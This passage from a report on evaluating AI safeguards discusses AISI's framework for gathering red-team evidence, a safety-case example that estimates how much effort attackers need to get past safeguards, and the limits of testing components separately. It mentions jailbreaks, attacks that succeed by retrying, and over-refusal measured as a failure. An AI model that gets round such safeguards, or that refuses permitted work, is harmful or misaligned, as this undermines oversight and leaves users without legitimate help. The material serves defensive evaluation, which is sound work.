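3. Gather evidence from human attackers, static tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The second step covers more types of safeguard than most published tests do. Besides safeguards on the model's behaviour, AISI includes measures that keep attackers from getting access and measures that maintain the defence over time. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker got most of its advantage from retrying, so a service that suspends accounts after repeated attempts might stop more attacks than in their tests, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

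In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a risk model to estimate how many would give up. This is more useful than a success rate alone, because ten hours of expert work might deter a casual attacker but not an organised group.

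AISI accepts that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes how to test components separately and combine the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements give reason for caution about this method, because their combined estimates were too low for both attack success and over-refusal. Testing components separately is a sensible way to find weak ones with less effort, but the developer should attack the assembled system at least once before relying on the combined figure. The example safety case also calls for measuring risk continually after release, for example through a reward programme for new jailbreaks, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict the service when attackers find a new method.
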